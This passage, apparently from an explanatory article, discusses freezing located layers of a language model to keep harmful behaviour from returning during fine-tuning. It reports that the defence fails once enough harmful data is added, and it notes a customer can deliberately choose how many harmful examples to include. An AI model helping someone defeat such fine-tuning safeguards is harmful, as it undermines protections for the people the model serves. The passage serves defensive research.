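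Whether a behaviour persists therefore depends on which layers are frozen, what the further training rewards, and how much of it there is. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of harmful data at which a freeze fails, along with the range in which it helps. For a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, freezing the located layers could limit the damage from a few harmful examples included by accident, but it offers little protection against a customer who chooses how many to include.
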